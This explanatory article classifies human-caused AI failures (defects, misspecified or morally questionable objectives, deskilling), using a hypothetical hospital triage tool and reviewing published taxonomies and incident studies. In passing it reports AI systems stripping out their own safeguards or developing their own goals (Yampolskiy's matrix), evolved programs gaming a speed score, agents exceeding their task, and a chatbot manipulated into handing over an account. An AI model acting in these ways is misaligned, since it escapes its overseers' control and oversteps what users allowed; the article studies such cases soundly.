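# How people cause AI failures: defects, misdirected goals and deskilling

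## What counts as a human-caused failure

A human-caused artificial intelligence (AI) failure is a harm that results from a choice or omission by the people who commissioned, built, deployed or operated an AI system. They can build the system badly, so that it does something they never intended, or build it competently but give it the wrong objective. They can also build a useful system that gradually weakens the skills of the people who work with it and must take over when it stops. These three categories are a working division, and published classifications of AI failure cover them unevenly.

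### Incidents and the people behind them

Much of the record on these failures consists of *AI incidents*: reported events in which the behaviour or use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Definitions vary, which affects what gets counted, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could have led to such harm but did not a "hazard". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual for a public archive of AI incidents,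 count alleged near harms as incidents too.

Suppose hospital software sends a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, and a passing consultant notices his colour and gets him treated in time. The archive's editors would record an incident, while the OECD's scheme would class it as a hazard. If the software's own safety check had caught the error, the editors would usually record no incident, because they require something independent of the system to have averted the harm. The archive's wider definition is more useful for studying causes, because the same mistake can kill a patient or only delay his treatment, depending on whether someone happens to notice it.

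Neither definition requires the AI system to be the sole cause. Atherton and McGregor have their editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the system is "implicated", which doesn't imply that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law. "Human-caused failure" is a stronger claim than "incident" because it attributes the failure to people. Many human-caused failures never become incidents because nobody notices or reports them.

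People in four roles can be at fault. Those who commission a system decide that it should exist and what it is for. Those who build it choose the data, write the code and test the result. Those who deploy it put it into a particular workplace and set the rules for its use, and those who operate it use it every day. One organisation may fill several of these roles. Atherton and McGregor use only two, developer and deployer, and define a deployer as anyone who selected, authorised, implemented, operated or intentionally used the system. That suits an index, but it puts the director who bought a tool in the same category as the nurse who used it, and the two rarely deserve equal blame.

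### One triage tool, failing in different ways

A hypothetical emergency department buys a tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The tool reads the nurse's notes and the patient's record, then ranks the patients in the waiting room. The failures in this example are also hypothetical.

In the first version, a programmer writes the table that converts diagnosis codes into urgency points and leaves out the code for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software gives a missing code zero points instead of raising an error, so a woman with sepsis ends up behind a man with a sprained wrist. Neither the programmer nor the hospital wanted this. The omission is a *defect*, a fault in requirements, design, data, code, testing or configuration that makes a system behave differently from how its makers intended. The testers who never ran a sepsis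 case through the tool share responsibility.

In the second version, the code has no defects. The developers want to rank patients by medical need, but hospital records have no column for need, so they train the tool to predict what each patient's care will cost. Cost is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. It is a plausible proxy because sicker people tend to cost more. Suppose two patients have equally bad hearts, and each needs $12,000 of care a year. One gets all of it. The other cannot take time off for appointments and gets only a third, which costs $4,000. The tool ranks the first patient well ahead. Cost is roughly need multiplied by the share of that need that is treated, so a ranking by cost matches a ranking by need only among people with the same access to care. Greater accuracy would not help, because even a perfect forecast of next year's bills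 would reproduce the gap.

The type of failure depends on how cost became the target. If nobody noticed the difference between cost and need, the tool has a *misspecified objective*, a goal written down or measured in such a way that pursuing it well departs from what its setters wanted. Alternatively, the hospital's owner may have asked for that target because early treatment of the most expensive patients keeps the annual bill down, and accepted that people with poor access to care would wait longer. The tool then has a *morally questionable objective*, a goal that its setters want but that others have serious grounds to judge wrong or unlawful. The software could be identical in both cases, so an engineer would need the contract, the emails and the minutes of the meeting to tell which had happened.

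The third version has no coding error and ranks by need. For three years it works well, and the nurses read the order off a screen instead of working it out from a patient's breathing and colour. One winter night the network fails for six hours. Nurses who triaged competently before the tool arrived now do it badly, and a patient dies in the waiting room. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Until the outage there was nothing to report, and the department may well have been safer than ever. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. People are often more capable when they work with a machine but may become less capable alone, though the field evidence for this loss is contested.

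### The test that separates them

Three questions sort these cases, and they work best in this order.

1. Did the system do what its makers meant it to do? If it did not, it has a defect.
2. If it did, would the makers still endorse the objective on seeing what it rewards in practice? If they would not, they misspecified it. If they would, and others have serious grounds to object, the objective is morally questionable.
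3. If the objective stands up, did the harm come through a change in the people around a working system?

"Meant" in the first question refers to what the makers set out to build, rather than the broader good they hoped it would do. Otherwise every misspecified objective would count as a defect too. The developers of the cost-ranking tool set out to predict cost and succeeded, so their tool passes the first question and fails the second. Defects and bad objectives are hardest to tell apart in the requirements document, where both are mistakes made before any programming starts. If the writers forget to list sepsis, the document contains a defect, but if they choose cost as the thing to rank by, it contains a bad objective.

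The second question is hypothetical, so it is hard to answer from evidence. The best guide is often what people do after they learn the facts. If an owner sees the two heart patients and changes the target, that suggests the target was a mistake, but if he keeps it, he has endorsed it, whatever he intended when he signed the contract. A tool can therefore go from misspecified to morally questionable with no change to the software, once someone reads the audit and leaves the target in place. "The makers" may also disagree with each other, for example if the vendor is appalled by an objective that the hospital is content with.

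One event may have several contributing causes, and the questions apply to each. If the tool drops the sepsis code when the nurses on shift can no longer spot sepsis themselves, a defect and a loss of skill both contribute to the failure.

The three questions do not cover every harm. A triage tool built for adults may work as its makers intended, with a sound objective and alert, skilled staff, and still rank patients badly in a children's hospital. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this *integration harm*, meaning unintended harm from placing a working system in an unsuitable setting. CSET also uses the term *harm by design* for harm from AI systems developed for harmful purposes. This only partly overlaps with the morally questionable objective, because the owner who wants savings does not intend to hurt anyone.

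Atherton and McGregor distinguish failure from misuse, as when a fraudster uses a faked video in a scam, and from security incidents, as when an attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. They treat these as overlapping ways of looking at an event. If an outsider breaks into the triage tool to move a relative up the queue, his act is an attack rather than a failure by the hospital or its vendor, though the security weakness he exploited may be such a failure.

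### Deskilling and its neighbours

"Deskilling" can mean a loss of ability in a person, but historians and sociologists of labour use it in an older sense, for a change in jobs, and this still causes confusion. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) traces the older sense to Harry Braverman, who argued that managers separated the planning of work from its execution and kept the planning for themselves, leaving workers with less discretion and less valued jobs. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two senses as aligned, since work that managers have split into standard tasks calls for less expertise. The two changes often occur together, but either can happen without the other. If the hospital replaces its triage nurses with clerks who type symptoms into the tool, it has deskilled the job, although the nurses, now on other wards, have not yet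 lost any skill. The nurses in the winter outage kept their posts, pay and formal authority but lost their skill. From here on, "deskilling" means the loss in the person.

A nurse who joined the department after the tool did has no triage skill to lose. She never formed one, because the tool did the work she would have learned from. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, calls this *never-skilling*, following a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Ke and colleagues. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition". *AI as Teammate* (2026) conjectures that never-skilling may be harder to see than deskilling, since there is no earlier performance to compare with the present one, and adds that direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees does not yet exist. Quinn also distinguishes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn wrong patterns of reasoning from a machine's errors. For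 example, a nurse who has watched the tool underrate sepsis for a year may come to underrate it herself.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) extends the idea to a profession in which nobody remembers how to do the task. How worrying that is depends partly on how likely the AI is to fail and for how long. A separate worry is that exercising a skill is valuable in itself. This would apply even if the AI never failed, but losing that value would not make an outage more dangerous.

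*Automation complacency*, reduced attention to a system that usually works, is the problem people most often mistake for deskilling. It can occur without any loss of skill. Suppose a triage tool ranks a grey, breathless man last. A nurse who could see at a glance that this is wrong shows complacency if she does not look up. If she looks, doubts the ranking and accepts it anyway, she shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Position* (2026) reports that, in studies of both, people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at detecting errors and intervening. Poor performance alone therefore does not show whether the cause is deskilling, complacency or bias. One test is to have the nurse assess the same patient with the tool switched off. If she triages him correctly, her skill is intact and the problem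 was her attention or her trust in the tool.

Complacency and skill loss probably reinforce each other. Some of the papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, and others treat it as the result. Both complacency and skill loss involve a change in the people around a working system, so both qualify under the third question of the test. They still need separate treatment, because a reminder to check the screen doesn't help a nurse who no longer knows what to look for.

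### What a classification is for

People sort failures to count them, decide who is responsible and choose a remedy. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that policymakers can write better rules to prevent repeat incidents if they know which types occur and how often. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that incident information helps insurers estimate risk and others judge whether a safety measure worked.

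But the categories must be specific enough to show which remedy is needed. In an early round of coding, CSET's analysts classified 72 of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. "Accident" would cover the missing sepsis code, the cost target that nobody questioned and the night of the outage, but each needs a different remedy. The missing code requires a corrected table and better tests. The cost-ranking tool would pass those tests every time because it predicts cost as specified, so somebody has to change the target. If the owner chose cost on purpose, the remedy probably lies with a regulator or a court. The remedy for the outage is regular practice without the tool.

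The same coding also included a responsible party, defined as whoever had operational control of the system or control over those who did. This definition fits the hospital in most of these cases but is a poor fit for the vendor's programmer.

The evidence differs by category. Some classifications come from reasoning about possible causes, as with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's matrix, and others from coded incident reports, as with CSET's six mechanisms of harm. Investigators and courts can examine a defective system in detail. Auditors find a misspecified objective by comparing a score with what it is supposed to measure, or a company discloses the problem itself. Proof that someone wanted a questionable objective tends to come from inquiries, leaked documents and enforcement cases. Accident reports show supervisors who stopped checking, while detecting skill loss requires field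 studies of professionals working unaided, or controlled experiments.

Incident records are less suited to capturing skill loss than the other categories. Atherton and McGregor ask for a specific event, and they file a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases as an "issue" instead of an incident. The records would omit three years of fading skill in the triage room, but they might include the death during the outage, quite possibly as a network fault.

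## Classifications derived by reasoning about causes

Some classifications start from how a failure could happen, and their authors look for cases afterwards, if at all. The oldest come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and describe what people do wrong. Later authors who applied the same approach to AI mostly described what goes wrong with the system and largely left out the loss of human skill.

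### Human error and automation

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by how they related to the person's intentions. In a *slip*, someone carries out a sound plan wrongly, usually because their attention wanders. In a *lapse*, they forget part of the plan. In a *mistake*, they do what they planned to do, but the plan was wrong. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually without intending harm.

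These types do not correspond one-to-one with defects and misspecified objectives. In the triage example, the missing sepsis code is a defect whatever its cause. The programmer had a lapse if he knew the code belonged in the table and forgot it, but he made a mistake if he wrongly believed that another part of the software dealt with sepsis. The developers who trained the tool to predict cost also made a mistake, because they carried out their plan and the plan was wrong. An owner who chose cost as the target to save money made no error in Reason's sense, since he got what he planned. His choice was a violation if a rule forbade it, and otherwise it fits none of Reason's types.

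The nurses' errors on the night of the outage are ordinary lapses and mistakes, but for three years before it nobody had done anything that looked unsafe. Reason came closer to describing skill loss with *latent errors*, which are decisions by designers and managers that do no harm until something else triggers the harm. Letting the nurses stop practising fits that description, and so does the missing sepsis code, which harms nobody until a patient with sepsis arrives. The idea gives an investigator a reason to look further back in time, but it doesn't specify what kind of fault to expect there.

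Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), moved from single acts to the way people and automation work together. They used four terms:

- *Use*: operators choose to switch the automation on or off.
- *Misuse*: operators rely on it too much, and so monitor it badly or make biased decisions.
- *Disuse*: operators neglect or ignore it, commonly because of false alarms.
- *Abuse*: designers automate a task, and managers install the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

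Disuse can be a reasonable response to a badly set alarm. Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for nine in ten septic patients and one in ten of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 10 of them septic, it will sound 108 times and be right 9 times. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Their "misuse" covers automation complacency and automation bias, whereas recent writers on AI use the word for what fraudsters do.

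Abuse is an early form of the third category, because the machine works and the harm comes through the people around it. It also shifts responsibility from operators to designers. A manager may blame a nurse who stops checking the screen, but Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. Designers who automate everything they can leave the operator with the remaining tasks, often the dull job of watching.

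Abuse and skill loss still differ. A designer can degrade people's performance by overloading or boring them without reducing their skill. Skill loss can occur without abuse because Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse requires neglect. For example, a hospital might think carefully about its nurses and run monthly drills, yet still see their skills fade. The four terms also take the automation's purpose for granted and have no separate category for a coding error or a bad target, which would appear only through the operators' response to it.

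### Yampolskiy's matrix

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous. Its matrix has two rows, for danger that arises before or after deployment, and four columns for causes. Three of the causes are external: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the system's surroundings. The fourth, "independently", covers changes the system makes to itself. Yampolskiy's examples range from the routine to the very speculative.

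| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Builders make a weapon, or an insider sabotages the software | Bugs, badly weighted goals, goals misaligned with human values | Someone obtains a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | Hackers corrupt a safe system, or a user orders it to break the law | Bugs nobody caught, misread commands, badly thought-out orders | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A more advanced system strips out its own safeguards |

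The matrix separates identical faults that have different origins. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker who reverses a sign in a medical system's fitness function, the formula that scores its performance, so that the system tries to maximise cases of cancer. That fault belongs under "on purpose", after deployment. If a programmer had typed the wrong sign by accident, the same fault would belong under "by mistake", before deployment. The first case calls for tighter access control and the second for code review.

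Yampolskiy's classification does much less to separate the categories of human-caused failure. It lists simple bugs, disproportionate weights in the fitness function and misaligned goals together as design mistakes. The missing sepsis code and the unquestioned cost target therefore fall in the same cell, although testing could catch only the missing code.

The same cell also holds systems that work exactly as their builders intended. Yampolskiy's examples are an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce Sharia law and one that the West correctly designs to enforce liberal democracy. Each side may consider the other's system malevolent. Classifying these systems as "by mistake" is odd, since both builders got what they wanted. He probably did so because he reserves "on purpose" for systems that somebody makes dangerous deliberately, and neither builder thinks his own system is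 dangerous.

A morally questionable objective therefore does not fit clearly into either column. The owner who ranks patients by cost acts deliberately but does not set out to hurt anyone. Yampolskiy's remark establishes that whether an objective is morally questionable depends on who is judging, but it offers no way to tell a serious objection from a difference of taste. Without that distinction, almost any system that someone opposes would qualify as morally questionable.

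He was more concerned with deliberate malevolence, which he considered the most important problem in AI safety and the hardest to defend against. He argued that sceptics could dismiss other dangers as side effects that might never appear in a finished system, but could not say this about a system that somebody built to be dangerous.

Yampolskiy's table has no cell for skill loss. Each column describes a way for an AI system to acquire an undesirable property, but in the triage example the nurses' skills changed between the first winter and the third while the tool stayed the same. He uses the "Environment" column for cosmic rays and alien signals, so skill loss does not fit there either. He counts technological unemployment as a mild danger, but that is the loss of a job rather than a skill.

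### Four dimensions instead of two

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, extended this work to dozens of reported failures. They first considered a list of sources of computer risk that Peter Neumann had drawn up in 1994, which ran from mistakes in requirements to faulty upgrades. They set it aside as too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and rated each failure on four dimensions of their own:

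- *Consequences*: the kind of harm, such as physical, financial or cultural, and whether it falls on individuals, corporations or communities.
- *Agency*: accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, negligent if someone could have, intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if someone meant to do harm.
- *Preventability*: from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
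- *Stage*: the point in the product's life at which the problem entered, from concept, design, development and testing to operation and decommissioning.

The concept stage is the most useful addition here, because it lets people ask whether the system should have been built at all. Scott and Yampolskiy put Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre at that stage, and rate it intentional and trivially preventable. That combination is close to a morally questionable objective. But Scott and Yampolskiy follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining failure as a system's inability to perform its expected function, and the censorship software does what its builders wanted. They still call it a failure because many Western observers would consider its consequences socially harmful. They are using one standard for whether a system works and another for whether it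 ought to, and a reader who sees only the label "failure" cannot tell which they applied.

Misspecified objectives have no level of their own. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staff to business needs hour by hour and left workers with erratic shifts. Scott and Yampolskiy rate this failure as negligent, trivially preventable and caused by design. The "negligent" rating fits only if nobody at the company foresaw how the target would affect workers' schedules. If managers foresaw the effect and considered the savings worth it, the rating should be "intentional". Scott and Yampolskiy concede that ratings of agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective.

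In one of Scott and Yampolskiy's clearer examples, a researcher evolved simulated creatures and scored them on average ground speed, hoping they would run, walk or swim. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by toppling over. The program measured speed as he had told it to, but he plainly did not want toppling. Scott and Yampolskiy treat such results as a sign of how inventive these programs are at breaking rules. It would be just as accurate to blame the score, since no written rule prohibited falling over.

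Scott and Yampolskiy could record skill loss as a mental consequence for individuals, although they define those as changes in mental states such as beliefs. That would record it as a harm, but in the triage room it was also a cause, because the patient died when the nurses could no longer sort the queue. None of the four dimensions has a value for skill loss as a cause. Scott and Yampolskiy quote Leveson's warning that automation can make a system harder to manage in a crisis, but apply it to the growing complexity of AI rather than to the people managing it.

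### Errors of omission and commission

Banerjee and Chanda (2020), in *AI Failures*, began with five headings: omission errors in design, commission errors in design, misreading of input, inadequate hardware, and the inability of AI to make moral judgements. An omission error is failing to do something necessary, and a commission error is doing something one should not have done. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, replaced the headings with a grid that crosses these two kinds of error with three places where they can occur, the system's inputs, processing and outputs. The six cells contain 28 specific factors to look for.

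An investigator using the grid checks the inputs first, considers the processing only after ruling them out, and considers the outputs last. The missing sepsis code could count as an omission in the input, because the developers left out a situation the tool would have to handle. The tool also gave the missing code zero points and continued, which matches another factor, failing to stop when it meets an error. An investigator who follows the order strictly would add the sepsis code and look no further, so the tool would still give zero points to the next missing code.

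Chanda and Banerjee warn that the cells of their classification are not strictly separate, and they have moved some failures themselves. In 2020 they attributed one failure, in which a boy unlocked his mother's iPhone with his own face, to inadequate hardware. In 2022 they called it an omission in the input, because the designers had not covered a variation on a familiar situation. They also moved the false matches that Amazon's face-recognition tool produced for politicians of colour from an omission in design to a commission in processing. Reclassifying a failure changes its likely repair, which for the iPhone went from better sensors to more varied training cases.

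They count a decision as a failure only when it goes against the objectives people designed the system for, and they exclude the deliberate use of AI to harm people. By that definition, the cost-ranking tool has not failed, whether its designers set its target through an oversight or on purpose.

Bad objectives still appear in the grid, but as data problems. PredPol, a program that tells police where to patrol, learned from the crimes officers had recorded rather than from all the crimes that took place. It sent officers back to neighbourhoods with large minority populations, where they recorded more crime, and the new records strengthened the pattern. Chanda and Banerjee classify this as a commission error in the input. Recorded crime was also a poor proxy for crime, because it depended partly on where the police had already been. Chanda and Banerjee suggest using other sources of information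 or sometimes sending officers to places the program had not picked. They also say that AI is the wrong tool for the job, a judgement about the objective that corresponds to none of their 28 factors.

The grid takes human skill for granted. One of its output factors is that a system has no way to consult a human about a difficult decision. Adding one helps if the human still knows the answer, and on the night of the outage the nurses did not. In another of Chanda and Banerjee's cases, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped behind a reversing lorry and did not sound its horn before they collided. The attendant could have sounded it, but company policy was to lock the manual controls in a storage compartment during rides. Chanda and Banerjee class the collision as a situation that the developers had left out, but the company's decision to limit what the attendant could do was at least as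 important.

### From the matrix to entity, intent and timing

Yampolskiy's matrix had a second life in a much larger project. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifications. The project is based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its figures here are from the March 2026 version. The researchers needed a way to sort risks by cause and chose the matrix as a starting point, because other authors often cited it and because it was simple, comprehensive and adequately defined. They used it to code a sample of risks, noted what did not fit, revised the categories and tried again. After three rounds the categories had stabilised into three separate questions:

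- *Entity*: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: did the risk arise before or after deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for risks that fit both options or whose descriptions don't specify one. The change separated cause from intent, which Yampolskiy's columns had combined. His "independently" identifies the cause of a failure, while "on purpose" and "by mistake" describe intent. Nothing directly replaces his "environment" column.

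Defining intent by expected outcomes also helps classify the owner who ranks patients by cost, who had no obvious place in Yampolskiy's columns. He expects people with poor access to care to wait longer, so the risk counts as intentional even though he bears them no ill will. The drawback is that this definition puts him in the same category as people who build weapons.

About 86 per cent of the risks were described in enough detail to code. Of these, the researchers attributed 42 per cent to AI systems, 38 per cent to humans and 20 per cent to "other". Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. Some 62 per cent of risks arose after deployment and 13 per cent before it. The most common combination, at 18 per cent, was deliberate human action after deployment. Human error before deployment, which includes most defects and misspecified objectives, made up 3 per cent.

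That 3 per cent is weak evidence of how often people build systems badly, because it is a share of entries in lists of risks. A risk that ten authors mention counts ten times, whether or not it has ever harmed anyone. Slattery and colleagues say that judging the right balance would require evidence on frequency and severity, which they did not collect.

The wording of the lists also affects the results, because the researchers coded each risk as its author had presented it. A warning that AI systems may disadvantage poor patients would probably be coded as a risk from AI, while a warning that developers may choose poor training data would be coded as a risk from humans, even though both could describe the same risk. The near-even split between humans and machines may therefore depend a good deal on how authors phrased the risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address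 the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards, but the split is not strong enough evidence for that. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

Skill loss probably belongs under "other" for entity, since it arises between people and a machine. That category also includes every risk whose author left the cause unclear, so the totals don't show how often skill loss appears. The repository also sorts risks by type of harm, and its description of lost human autonomy includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". As in Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, skill loss is treated as something AI does to people, and the accidents that follow from it have no separate category.

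### The triage room in two schemes

Here is how the four triage failures might look under two of these schemes. The consequences are physical harm to individuals in every case.

| Failure | Agency and stage, after Scott and Yampolskiy | Entity, intent and timing, after Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sepsis code | Negligent, development | Human, unintentional, before deployment |
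| Cost target that nobody questioned | Negligent, design | Human, unintentional, before deployment |
| Cost target chosen to save money | Intentional, concept | Human, intentional, before deployment |
| Skill lost before the outage | Negligent, operation | Other, unintentional, after deployment |

Both schemes distinguish the owner who chose cost on purpose. The missing code and the unquestioned target fall into the same MIT categories, although they need different remedies. They fall into different stages in Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, but only because the programmer in this example made the mistake while writing code. If whoever wrote the requirements document had forgotten sepsis, both failures would have entered at the design stage with the same rating for agency.

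The outage is the only one of the table's four failures that both schemes place after deployment, so it is easy to find. A real database would list it among thousands of operating errors. A nurse who ignored a correct ranking because she was in a hurry could also count as negligent at the operation stage.

### Categories without cases

The main objection to all these schemes is that reasoning can show only that a failure is possible, not that it happens. Yampolskiy's matrix gives the same space to software bugs as to a hostile program received from space. Scott and Yampolskiy give the plots of the *Terminator* films the same kind of codes as the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave real patients overdoses. A hospital with money for either better testing or regular drills needs to know which failure is more common and which does more harm. It can learn this only from cases, so other researchers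 have built their categories from incident reports.

Defenders can reply that anyone who builds categories from incident reports alone will miss failures that are rare, slow or hard to see, and will learn of new ones only after they have hurt people. Reasoning about causes can help people identify such failures in advance. For example, a manager who has read Parasuraman and Riley on abuse has a reason to test the triage nurses with the tool switched off in its first year, before any outage.

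The reply is good, but it holds only for failures that somebody has thought of. Slattery and colleagues sorted harms from AI into 24 types and found that the average list covered 8 of them. Yampolskiy's 2015 classification included cosmic rays and messages from space but not a nurse forgetting how to triage, though Parasuraman and Riley had described the kind of neglect that leads to this in 1997.

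## Classifications built from incident reports

Researchers who build their categories from real incidents take most of their reports from two public archives, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Both depend heavily on journalists, which limits what anyone can learn from the archives.

### From cases to categories

An analyst starts by sampling incidents from an archive, preferably at random, because choosing the ones she remembers would produce categories that fit famous incidents. Even a random sample represents only the archive, not all AI failures. She then does *open coding*, which means writing a short description of what went wrong in each case without a fixed list of labels. For the triage tool she might write "no points for sepsis", "ranks by cost" and "nurses could not sort the queue unaided". She groups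 similar descriptions, defines each group, and rereads the cases to check whether the definitions fit.

Most of the effort in building a classification goes into splitting and merging groups. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified failures of AI agents, systems that take actions towards a user's goal, such as running code or buying goods. They separated cases in which the user saw a problem but had no time to stop it from cases in which the user tried to stop it and failed. They merged cases in which users could not tell what the agent had access to with cases in which the agent exceeded its task, because in both the agent went further than users thought they had allowed. They needed more than sixteen rounds on a random sample of 200 incidents to settle the definitions.

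Categories built from incident reports still depend on what the researchers wanted to know when they started. These researchers split groups according to what the user could have done. To a nurse, the missing sepsis code and the cost target are both errors that nobody noticed in time, but an engineer who has to repair them would put them in separate groups.

### Checking that two coders agree

A category is of little use if only its inventor can recognise it, so two people usually code the same incidents independently and compare results. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them when a category is rare, because both will answer "no" most of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

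κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders judge whether skill loss contributed to each of 100 incidents. Each says yes to 10, including the same 6, and both say no to 86, so they agree on 92. By chance they would both say yes 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If each coder had said yes to half of the incidents, the same 92 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.84. The lower figure is fair in the first case because the coders agreed on only 6 of the 14 incidents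 in which either of them saw skill loss.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 for deciding whether each of 50 candidate incidents belonged in their study. Two of them then coded 139 incidents independently, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for the different kinds of failure. This agreement is high, but the same two people had spent sixteen rounds writing the definitions. Coders who had only the written codebook might well agree less.

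The figures for rare categories are also sensitive to a few disagreements. The kappa for emotional and cognitive dependency is 0.81. If that category was as common among the 139 incidents as in the whole study, each coder would have marked about 11 of them, and roughly four disagreements would produce that figure. Two more would lower it to about 0.7.

Two coders can agree and still be wrong. If a reporter blames a nurse for a death without mentioning that the software was missing code, both coders will probably blame the nurse.

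### How the harm came about

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of CSET identified six mechanisms by which AI systems lead to harm, three intentional and three unintentional. She used more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database that CSET had already reviewed. For each incident, CSET's analysts had traced a "chain of harm", the series of events from deployment to injury, and they required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann based the six mechanisms on patterns that recurred in these chains. She then tested them on a fresh random sample of 200 incidents, because the original incidents were not a random sample and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023.

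| Mechanism | Definition | Nearest category of human-caused failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose | Morally questionable objective, in part |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against its developers' intentions | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes or stops what the system does | None, unless a defect let the attacker in |
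| **Unintentional** | | |
| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | Defect, sometimes misspecified objective |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its errors | Complacency, automation bias or skill loss |
| Integration harm | A working system causes harm as a side effect of its setting | Misspecified objective, or none |

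The matches in the last column are approximate, and some are poor. The "harm by design" category covers weapons that an army may use lawfully, apps that make fake nude images, and online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands. Of these, only the marketplaces are much like the hospital owner who ranks patients by cost, because they also wanted money and the harm fell on others.

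Integration harm is broader than the earlier example of an adult triage tool in a children's hospital suggests. Hoffmann includes the Starbucks scheduling software, which prioritized savings over predictable hours, and Amazon's product search, which was meant to show popular and relevant goods but promoted misinformation about vaccines. In both cases the problem was the software's objective. Integration harm is probably the best place to start looking for misspecified objectives in her data, but some will be under AI failures, because biased output is classified there. The cost-ranking tool fits both categories. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms per incident, so a coder could select both and still not know whether to repair the software or change its objective.

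Hoffmann's category of failures of human oversight also mixes different kinds of case, including reviewers who accepted a machine's dubious findings of cheating in language tests and doctors who followed a patient's opioid risk score because they feared losing their licences. Those doctors may have been skilled, attentive and sceptical of the score. She attributes oversight failures to cognitive biases, institutional pressure and badly designed handovers between machine and human, but does not list lost skill as a cause.

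In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures, by far the most common mechanism. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but she could not tell which, since outsiders seldom know whether someone abused an existing model or built one for the purpose. Overall, most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. The 89 AI failures include biased output from systems that may have done just what their developers specified, so the figure is not a count of defects. Hoffmann gives no figure for agreement between coders.

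She warns that intent is a spectrum. Negligence and reckless disregard for harm that anyone could have foreseen fall between unforeseeable accidents and obviously deliberate harm. Placing an incident on that spectrum requires knowing how the company made its decisions, which outsiders rarely do. In unclear cases, she treats the harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

The rule is fair to the accused, but it biases the results. The owner who chose cost to save money would be classified under integration harm until evidence of that motive emerged, such as leaked emails. Counts like Hoffmann's therefore probably understate morally questionable objectives, and her finding that most harm is unintentional results partly from the rule.

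The six mechanisms are more useful for choosing remedies. Hoffmann suggests bans or strict controls for harm by design, impact assessments before deployment for integration harm, and complaint procedures with human review for failures that testing does not prevent. She is less hopeful about oversight, because explaining a system's output to its users can make their biases worse, and users who know more about AI sometimes distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

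Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm is only weakly related to how capable a model is, and that rules based on computing power will miss much of the danger. Her examples of harm from simple, single-purpose tools support the claim about rules. They are weaker evidence for the claim about capability, because she did not measure how often each kind of system causes harm relative to how widely people use it.

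### What people could do about it

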